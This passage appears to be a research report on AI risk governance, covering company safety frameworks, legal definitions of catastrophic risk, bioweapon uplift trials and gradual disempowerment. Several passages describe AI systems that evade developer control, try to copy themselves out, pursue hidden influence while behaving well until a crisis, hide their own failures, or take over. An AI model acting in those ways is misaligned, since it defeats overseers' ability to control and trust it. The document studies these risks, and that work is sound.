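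Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk, where 10% means a framework barely acknowledged the subject. Amazon and G42 suggested that their testers might come across new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process for finding them. Nine companies also scored 10% or less on watching for new risks after release.

SaferAI based these scores only on what each company had promised in its framework, so a company that searches for new risks without promising to do so would get no credit. Anthropic, for instance, published work on open-ended testing in 2022, but SaferAI did not count research papers because they may describe an experiment that has since ended. Other assessors reach different results when they include such material. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%.

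The study also measured only whether a promise existed, not how good it was. Scoring involved judgement, although at least two other researchers reviewed every score and SaferAI published its reasoning. The criteria came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that ranked third.

The results are somewhat out of date because SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the company released a complete rewrite in February 2026. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports that explain how Anthropic selects its threat models, which should make omissions easier to see. It also lets the company add threats to the four it must cover. But it does not describe a process for discovering new kinds of risk, so the rewrite would probably do little to raise Anthropic's score on that criterion.

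### What the laws count

Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The laws cover many of the same threats as the frameworks, such as weapons and loss of control, but define the scope of those threats differently.

Under SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer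 or user.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined *critical harm* as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December brought it much closer to California's law.

The EU AI Act defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market that can spread widely through the products and services that use those models. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that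 signatories must always assess.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | No minimum |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion | $1 billion or more | No minimum |
| Single incident? | Yes | No | No |
| Threats covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes by AI, loss of control | Weapons, certain crimes by AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks |

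Suppose AI-written code contributes to 100 hospital outages over ten years, and each outage kills two people. The 200 deaths would not count under California's law, because no single incident killed more than 50. They still would not count if one shared flaw shut down all the hospitals on the same day, because nobody would have built a weapon, and the model would not have committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The original New York text had no single-incident rule, so the deaths would have met its threshold of 100 victims, but it too required a weapon or a crime.

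The outages could qualify under EU law because they affect public health and faulty code can spread through many products. But the law also requires the risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and a company might argue that older models write equally bad code. This requirement is similar to OpenAI's "net new" criterion, and it could exclude harms from very wide use of ordinary AI.

The Code also requires signatories to look beyond its four named risks. They must use sources such as research, incident data and information about the model to identify other possible threats to health, safety, security, rights or society, and then decide which of these are systemic. Its examples include threats to economic security and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. It also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Unlike the catch-all category in a fault tree,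 this requirement comes with instructions for finding the risks that belong in it. How much it adds will depend on how hard companies look, since they are the first to judge which risks count.

SaferAI's low scores for finding new risks do not reflect promises like this one, which a company may make outside its main framework. Several companies now keep separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its policy and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. The framework uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones.

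The definitions differ so much that separate documents are understandable. OpenAI's minimum for severe harm is hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times California's. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage could count as a catastrophe under California's law but be too small for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A slow decline in trust in elections might concern the EU but fall outside both OpenAI's and California's definitions.

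California's single-incident rule makes it easier to establish who caused a harm, because investigators can count the victims of one event and trace what the model did. If the harm came from a decade of outages, the developer could blame the hospitals, their suppliers or the people who failed to check the code. Easier proof would be a strong reason for the rule if SB 53 made companies pay for disasters, but the law mainly requires them to publish their frameworks, follow them, and report serious incidents. A company can describe how it looks for slow harm without anyone having to prove who caused it.

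The fines may also encourage companies to write vaguely. SaferAI reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to prefer phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which SaferAI already found in most frameworks. The fines could also discourage a company from promising to search for unknown risks, because a regulator might later ask why it had missed one.

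## Have framework thresholds changed what safety researchers work on?

When an AI company sets a capability threshold, somebody has to test whether a model has reached it and build the safeguards that the threshold requires. This has influenced what some researchers at Anthropic work on, and Amazon has designed a large experiment around the wording of several companies' safety frameworks. There is much less evidence that thresholds have reduced work on other dangers. Researchers were also studying some of the same threats before any company had a framework.

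### Pressure inside Anthropic

The most direct testimony comes from the Anthropic employee who led the February 2026 rewrite of the company's policy and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. When the new version came out, he published a long personal account of what the old one had achieved.

The old policy required Anthropic to make a model hard to jailbreak once the company could no longer rule out that the model would help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. He says researchers gave priority to *constitutional classifiers*, which monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, largely because of this requirement. The requirement also helped them get cooperation from the rest of the company, including engineers, who had to fit the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, and staff who had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked.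 He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy. But he is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and thinks moderate protection across more subjects might have been better.

He is more critical of the effect on security. Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this may have led the company to underinvest in many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks.

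The next level of the policy did not motivate people in the same way. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the goals seemed daunting and abstract. Anthropic could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope it would not have to meet the requirements soon. He also felt pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold, because crossing it could have required the company to pause development.

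The higher level motivated researchers less, and he attributes this more to its difficulty than to its vagueness. He saw no plausible way to meet it within about two years without drastically slowing development. He thinks the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and a broad target could be both.

This is one insider's view, and he gives no figures for staff or spending. He had reasons to criticise the policy he was replacing, but also to credit it with some success, since he had helped invent the approach. His doubts about the focus on model weights are more persuasive because he accepts some responsibility for that focus.

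Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* supports part of his account. It describes public goals as a "forcing function" that helps departments coordinate and set priorities, and says the old policy worked this way. It also records a shift in the opposite direction from the one he worried about, with resources moving from a specialised goal to a broader one. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects, which explore unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers, from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to put the resources into a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. Anthropic did not say how many people moved.

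The work on classifiers has probably helped with other threats too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes classifiers that also block risky cybersecurity requests. Each new subject needs its own rules about what to block, but a company that has already built classifiers into its products does not have to start again.

### Security levels named after attackers

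Security researchers have a similar set of thresholds. In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker a company should be able to stop. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states, much like the actors in Murray and colleagues' cyberattack scenarios.

Defining a security level by the attackers it must stop gives engineers something to test against, but they can still disagree about which attackers count. Some Anthropic employees thought the company's "ASL-3" standard required protection against skilled colleagues with authorised access to the model weights, while others thought it did not. Protecting against those colleagues would have required redesigning how the company works, whereas without that requirement engineers could have concentrated on outsiders.

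RAND's top security level is not yet achievable, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that aims for it may invest in research that becomes useful only years later, or never, and Anthropic's moonshot projects carry this risk. But many defences work against several kinds of attacker. A limit on outgoing data slows down a criminal, a spy and an AI system that tries to copy itself, even if engineers designed it with only one of them in mind.

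The levels are about protecting model weights, so they barely cover what happens when millions of people use a model as intended. A company could reach the top level without reducing the slow build-up of flaws in AI-written software.

### Trials with beginners

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", and other frameworks refer to novices or non-experts. Researchers need to recruit such people to find out whether a model helps them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a comparison between plans written with an unguarded model and plans written with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) moved the comparison into a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight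 and colleagues, 2026) used biology problems that people can solve on a computer.

Amazon's trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Reflection, a newer developer, also ran a small trial, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

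| Trial | Participants | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan, in up to two days | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
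| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written plans for four types of weapon | Uplift confirmed for one type, radiological |
| Reflection | A small group of novices | A written plan, with Reflection's model or a rival's | No statistically significant result |

The laboratory trial is the most realistic, but its main result is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the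 success rate or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

AI helped novices much more on computer-based tests than in the laboratory. Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not making full use of them. The participants knew whether they had AI, which might have affected their effort, and different groups worked on different kinds of problem. Still, the difference from the laboratory results is large enough for a company's choice of test to matter. A company that used only the computer-based test would probably worry more than one that used only the laboratory test.

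Amazon's trial provides the clearest written evidence that framework wording affects research. Gupta and colleagues compared several companies' frameworks and designed the trial around requirements they had in common. For most weapon types, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The team excluded more skilled people partly because most frameworks focus on whether a model creates a threat from people who could not otherwise pose one. If the frameworks had focused on professional scientists, Amazon would have needed different participants. The wording therefore shaped the study's design, although the team might have studied weapons anyway.

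The trial also shows a possible drawback of concentrating on one kind of weapon. Of the 11 studies that Gupta and colleagues list from 2023 to 2026, including their own, nine were only or mainly about biology. Yet when they tested all four types of weapon with the same method, biology caused the least concern and only the radiological plans met their test for uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model fell below the threshold when retested.

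Nobody carried out the plans, so the result does not show that radiological attacks have become easier in practice. OpenAI had stopped tracking this threat as a main category in 2025, partly because attackers would still need rare materials. The trial is a reason to recheck that assumption from time to time, but does not refute it.

### Questions these trials leave open

A trial with novices can't show how much AI helps an expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, while specialists gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk and will come first. If so, a more serious threat could already exist by the time a trial with novices gives a reassuring result.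 Researchers had already considered experts in 2024, when an early OpenAI trial recruited 50 experts and 50 students.

The trials also mostly test general-purpose chatbots. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommended paying more attention to AI models built specifically for biology, and studying every stage of an attack, including access to materials and laboratories. Hong and colleagues, for example, left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which made the experiment practical but removed some of the obstacles a real attacker would face.

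Slow harms, such as those from AI-written code that nobody reads, would need a different kind of study. Programmers might do better work with AI, but the hospitals that use their software might still become more likely to fail together. A larger trial comparing programmers with and without AI would measure their improvement more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the weakness the hospitals share.

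The trials may have used few resources that would otherwise have gone to such questions. Most of the laboratory participants were undergraduates paid by the hour, not safety researchers. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, helped fund the trials and would probably have spent the money on biological threats anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also contributed and might otherwise have funded different work. Specialists may be scarcer than money. Amazon needed 46 technical experts and 32 experts on attackers' operations to assess the plans, and some of them could have been studying other dangers.

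Thresholds do not automatically lead to trials, either. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed such a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks that covered help with weapons. OpenAI had, however, run a trial in 2024. A company can instead give a model test questions or ask experts to probe it, which is faster and cheaper. A threshold's wording limits which tests count as relevant, but the company decides how much effort to put into them.

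### From beginners to experts

Once a company accepts that a model may have reached a threshold, it has less reason to keep testing for it. Anthropic now treats its strongest models as capable of helping beginners with known weapons and applies the matching safeguards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, observes that Anthropic's testing therefore centres on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. The higher threshold, which covers new weapons, is concerned with this ability.

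Anthropic had begun recruiting experts before it rewrote that threshold in May 2026. In April, it tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training but no background in weapons. In one trial, participants wrote a laboratory protocol that graders checked for 18 critical failures. Those who used the new model averaged 4.3 failures, while those who used an earlier one averaged 6.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In another, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

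In one case, the researchers' idea of the danger came before the new wording, which complicates the idea that wording steers research. The April threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that many models already did so on a very literal reading. It tested for something more demanding, roughly the value of constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording to match.

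But the researchers may have got that idea partly from an older text. Anthropic noted that its test resembled a previous version of the policy, which described helping a team of entry-level PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class state programme. Old wording can evidently still influence tests after it has been officially replaced.

By September, Anthropic's tests closely matched the revised threshold. In one exercise, biologists had help from people skilled in using AI and were asked to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This result is directly relevant to whether AI can replace scarce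 experts, but it is weak evidence about an attack because there were only five teams and the task was defensive.

### Measuring the wider portfolio

Anthropic and Amazon are only part of the field, so another approach is to check which dangers appear in *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used several AI models to match benchmark questions to the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports that *Bench-2-CoP* found substantial gaps in coverage.

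The EU published the Code only in July 2025, and the study appeared the following month, so those gaps cannot show that the Code had failed to steer research. They do provide a baseline for later comparisons. If new benchmarks filled the gaps over the next few years, and benchmarks for risks outside the Code did not increase similarly, the Code would be a likely cause. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* presents a public tool that organises benchmark results by risk, which could make such comparisons easier to repeat.

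The analyst would also have to look beyond the Code's four named risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that these are largely traditional AI safety concerns, and that their entries barely mention fundamental rights, except the one on manipulation. Benchmarks could therefore cover all four risks well and still neglect much of what the Code asks companies to consider.

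Benchmark questions are a crude measure of effort, however. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions:

> 153 people × 37 sessions × 4 hours = 22,644 hours

That work added no questions to any benchmark, while an AI model can write thousands in a day. If researchers moved from question sets to human trials, they could therefore seem to be losing interest in weapons risks while spending more on studying them.

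Counting AI companies' safety papers would introduce another bias. Companies have good reasons to keep some work on weapons and security secret, and Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its roadmap. A count could therefore overstate the share of research on model behaviour. Records of staff time would be more useful, particularly if companies reported them by type of threat and included unpublished work, but no company appears to report them this way.

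In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse. Because the wording changed on a known date, researchers can compare the institute's work before and after.

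Despite its narrower-sounding new name, the institute continued to study risks other than human attackers. Its agenda later that year covered loss of control and the resilience of society, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which initially offered £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

It is hard to tell what the institute would have worked on under its old name, because the government changed its instructions along with the name. Any decline in work on bias could be due to the explicit exclusion of bias from those instructions. Comparing staff time and grants before and after February 2025 would show whether work on slow social harms also shrank, but a change in the government's priorities may have caused both the new name and any shift in research.

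### Did researchers already care about these threats?

Frameworks may simply record what researchers already thought was important, and there is good evidence for this in biology. In June 2023, three months before Anthropic released its first policy, researchers published a classroom exercise on whether chatbots could help non-scientists find dangerous biological information. RAND's first trial on planning biological attacks used models from that summer. So the scenario in which a chatbot helps a novice did not originate in a company's threshold.

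Anthropic also gives reasons for focusing on biological risk that have nothing to do with wording. In its 2025 explanation, it argued that a virus could spread far beyond its first victims, and that cheaper equipment and DNA synthesis had removed some of the practical barriers to an attack. It also said that every safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have listened to the same experts and reached the same conclusion.

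A threshold can still change what researchers work on, even if they were already concerned about the problem. Researchers may agree that jailbreaks matter but leave them to somebody else until the company sets a requirement. The Anthropic employee's claim is mostly about this later stage, when a shared concern becomes a project with staff and a deadline. Anthropic could help test his claim by publishing when researchers first proposed the classifiers, when the company approved the work, and when people joined it. A sharp increase in staff after the company adopted the requirement, with no new evidence of danger at the time, would support his claim.

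The publication date of a policy is a poor starting point for testing whether its thresholds changed what safety researchers work on. A proponent of one new policy began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before its release, so his colleagues had time to change their plans in advance. Comparing the months just before and after publication might therefore show no difference even if the policy had a large effect. The dates of drafts and internal announcements would be better starting points.

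Differences between companies could help as well. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the threats it tracks. An analyst could compare it with a company whose framework did not change on that subject, which rules out Google DeepMind, because it added harmful manipulation the same year. Imagine that both companies had ten researchers on the subject before the change, and that two years later OpenAI had four and the other company had eight:

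> estimated effect = (4 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −4 researchers

This is the difference-in-differences method from the COVID-19 research, which works only if the two teams were following similar trends beforehand. If OpenAI's researchers had already begun to leave, the company may have removed the category because interest was falling. If the four researchers moved to a threat that OpenAI still tracks, the framework probably helped redirect them. If they left the company to study persuasion at a university, only OpenAI would have lost their work.

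## Who works on diffuse and unknown AI failures, and does naming them help?

Slow harms tend not to meet the criteria AI companies use to choose which threats to track, so researchers have mostly had to make the case elsewhere for studying them. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers have described several ways such harm could build up. In January 2025 one of these descriptions got a memorable name, *gradual disempowerment*, and within two years it had workshops, benchmarks and critics. The name has helped researchers find questions they can study. It is less clear whether the name has brought more people to the subject. Much of the measurement so far concerns how individuals use chatbots, which is a small part of the original worry.

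### How harm could build up without a culprit

In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal crash. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its rivals. The company's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project at the time. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) use the crash to explain *structural risk*, the danger that comes from the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use a technology. AI can also change those circumstances. If it helped one state track another's missiles and submarines, both might be more willing to strike first in a crisis, which would make nuclear war more likely even if no AI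 system took part in it.

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as preventing crime. An automated police force might therefore suppress complaints and hide its own failures. For a while people would notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He also describes a faster danger, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well until a crisis gives them a reason to stop.

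Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes the *decisive* risk of a sudden AI takeover from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller problems make each other worse. In her example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, convincing fakes have polluted public debate, criminals exploit household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society has become so fragile that a modest shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Preventing that shock might only postpone the collapse, since another would soon follow.

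*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them for labour, spending and cooperation. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all this work, companies and states would have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system sought power. Governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens for a similar reason.

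Trying to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

| Account | What changes first | Does it need a final disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural risk | The pressures on people who make decisions | No, though it may lead to one, such as a war |
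| Christiano's loss of influence | Institutions pursue what they can measure | Not in the slow version |
| Accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken society | Yes, a shock that triggers collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions need people less | No |

### What the split between misuse and accidents leaves out

Many introductions to AI risk divide it into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where an AI system does something its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Someone worried about misuse will think about punishing offenders or restricting access, and someone worried about accidents will think about better engineering. Neither has much reason to ask why so many people were taking risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that asking how a slope became so steep may be more useful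 than asking what set off the avalanche.

Their test is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. If a would-be attacker changes his mind, the attack does not happen. But if one firm in thousands stops using AI-written code that nobody has read, hospitals are almost as likely to fail as before. A list that covers only misuse and accidents can easily omit this second kind of harm, even if everyone who uses it would agree that the harm matters.

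The Uber case also shows that the split doesn't have to be so limiting. People investigating an accident found the disabled brake and the commercial pressure behind it, so a good investigator can work back from a narrow description to the structural causes of an accident. That is harder before anything has happened, when researchers have to choose where to look. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and security specialists, because they often study bad outcomes that nobody intended.

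New threat categories, like the old ones, can leave out failures that nobody intends. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. He pointed out that much of the technical work is the same, since a company needs similar tools to monitor its users and its models. He suggested the category of "misaligned coalitions" instead, meaning groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. This could unite researchers who now work separately, but it leaves out gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any such group.

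### What followed the name

The idea of gradual disempowerment predates 2025. Kulveit and colleagues cite several earlier versions, including one from 2023 in which competing companies slowly hand control to machines. People had already described much the same danger in other words, so the name is a useful test of whether naming a danger helps. But the name's effect is hard to isolate, because AI also became much more capable after January 2025, which may have made the danger itself seem more pressing.

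A few months after the paper, one of its co-authors published *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a list of projects on subjects such as historical shifts of power, possible warning signs, and simulations of hundreds of interacting AI agents. The co-author thought a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and offered free comments on the first ten one-page plans submitted. The response was modest, but seven people did write and send a plan.

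The first workshop took place in July 2025. Its four organisers, listed in Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, had all co-written the original paper. One of them, David Duvenaud, hoped the event would show people that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there", but worried that it would instead suggest experts had the problem under control (the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* lists staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the planned speakers for the next event. A third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, invited economists, political scientists and sociologists as well as machine learning researchers (*Upcoming workshop on post-AGI civilizational equilibria*). Zwetsloot and Dafoe had wanted to involve these kinds of people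 seven years earlier.

Some of this activity would probably have happened anyway. Invited speakers at the second workshop included Kasirzadeh, who had published her own account before the name existed, and Deger Turan, a co-author of the paper. The label has also spread to older research, such as a 2015 study of how people use smartphones to avoid thinking, which Collins includes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. Counting everything with the label would overstate the growth of this research, much as searching grant summaries for the word "plague" may have overstated the growth of biodefence research.

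Funding for broad research also predates the name. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute announced £8.5 million for "systemic" AI safety, meaning research on how to protect society as a whole. Its announcement gave deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples, both fairly narrow threats. The institute's later Alignment Project began with £15 million, but the difference in size could reflect many things besides wording. A more informative approach would be to compare the applications and count how many people who answered the broad call proposed work on slow harms rather than on the examples.

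### From a worry to a measurement

Kulveit and colleagues suggested several things to measure. Economists could track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Political scientists could track how complex laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Kulveit and colleagues also asked how to tell AI that helps people from AI that replaces their influence. Researchers can start work on questions like these, whereas a general fear of losing control gives them nothing specific to study.

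Some of the first measurements concern individuals. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test suite for AI assistants, cites work by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues among its reasons for measuring how well assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word, and users treating the AI as an authority. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain.

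*Who's in Charge?* says it focuses on an individual form of disempowerment because that form is tractable to study. This is a sensible way to begin, but it shows how researchers can narrow a diffuse threat when they try to measure it. If a government stopped needing its citizens' taxes, a study of conversations would not detect the change, because those citizens could all still hold accurate beliefs and make their own decisions.

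Measures of whole societies have a different problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the influence people have at a given time from their chance of keeping or recovering it. It scores influence, H, from 0 to 1. Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence once a hazardous process, F, is under way:

> P(permanent loss, given F) = 1 − Q

Suppose one country has handed most decisions to AI but could easily take them back, so that H is 0.3 and Q is 0.95. In a second country, people still make most decisions, but their institutions are about to become impossible to reform, so H is 0.8 and Q is 0.6. The first country looks worse today, but its chance of permanent loss is 5%, while the second's is 40%. Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose are closer to H than to Q. Nobody has an obvious way to estimate Q, because no society has yet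 gone through the process.

Naming a risk can also make an estimate of it seem better supported than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked about the loss of human agency. One expert estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes and 5% with practical safeguards, citing gradual disempowerment and the permanent fixing of society's values. Naming gradual disempowerment gave a reason to take the risk seriously, but no method for arriving at 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

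Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, although new technologies have often provoked protest, conflict and changes of direction. This seems a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance and explain why they expect competition to weaken them. Researchers could still test his objection by studying industries that automate early. The account would need revising if people in those industries organise and win back some control, and would look stronger if they try and fail.

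A name can spread much faster than an understanding of what it refers to, and other readers have struggled to say what the theory of gradual disempowerment is. One commenter on the list of projects could not form a coherent model of it that matched the paper's claims. The list's author said some readers had reduced it to competition between companies or states, and might therefore think controlling competition would solve the whole problem.

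### Finding failures that nobody has named

Christiano's essay had a similar problem in 2019. Carl Shulman commented that its phrasing led readers to think no armed takeover was involved, and pointed to a Vox article that seemed to read it that way. He wanted a clear statement that AI systems would end up controlling the means of force. Christiano agreed there had been a miscommunication but thought that stressing robot armies would make people underestimate the problem. They might then look only for ways to stop AI from killing people, and miss the earlier point at which humans lost control.

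Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried about "telling a vivid story about one particular AI risk" without stressing that there were many others. He listed five scenarios that the essay left out or obscured, including AI-powered persuasion that makes everyone effectively insane, and groups of people who settle space and build terrible societies, believing they are utopias. Christiano's account was specific enough for a critic to identify what it omitted. Christiano replied that some of the scenarios were separate problems from the one he meant to describe.

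An experiment on healthcare supports the idea that stories can widen people's view. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, three types made up 79% of the answers: damage to health, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Other participants read a story, and a third group also discussed one interactively. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers spread more evenly over more types:

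> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in type i. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same score.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Story only | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Story and discussion | 3.701 | 13.0 |

Some harms, such as political and cultural ones, came up only in the discussion group. All 17 types came from an existing classification, so nobody discovered a strictly unknown failure, and the score does not measure whether the extra harms were important. But the result counts against the view that a specific story always limits people's thinking to what it describes.

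### How broad should AI safety be?

Whether diffuse failures get attention also depends on how people define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that the field often works with a narrower idea, though many researchers would say they already accept the broad one. Some people limit AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out much work on ethics, policy and the behaviour of institutions.

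Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the second and third communities will prevent less harm because they rule out some useful projects. They also think these restrictions make it harder to see when different problems share a cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from, so findings from a team working on one problem may help a team working on the other.

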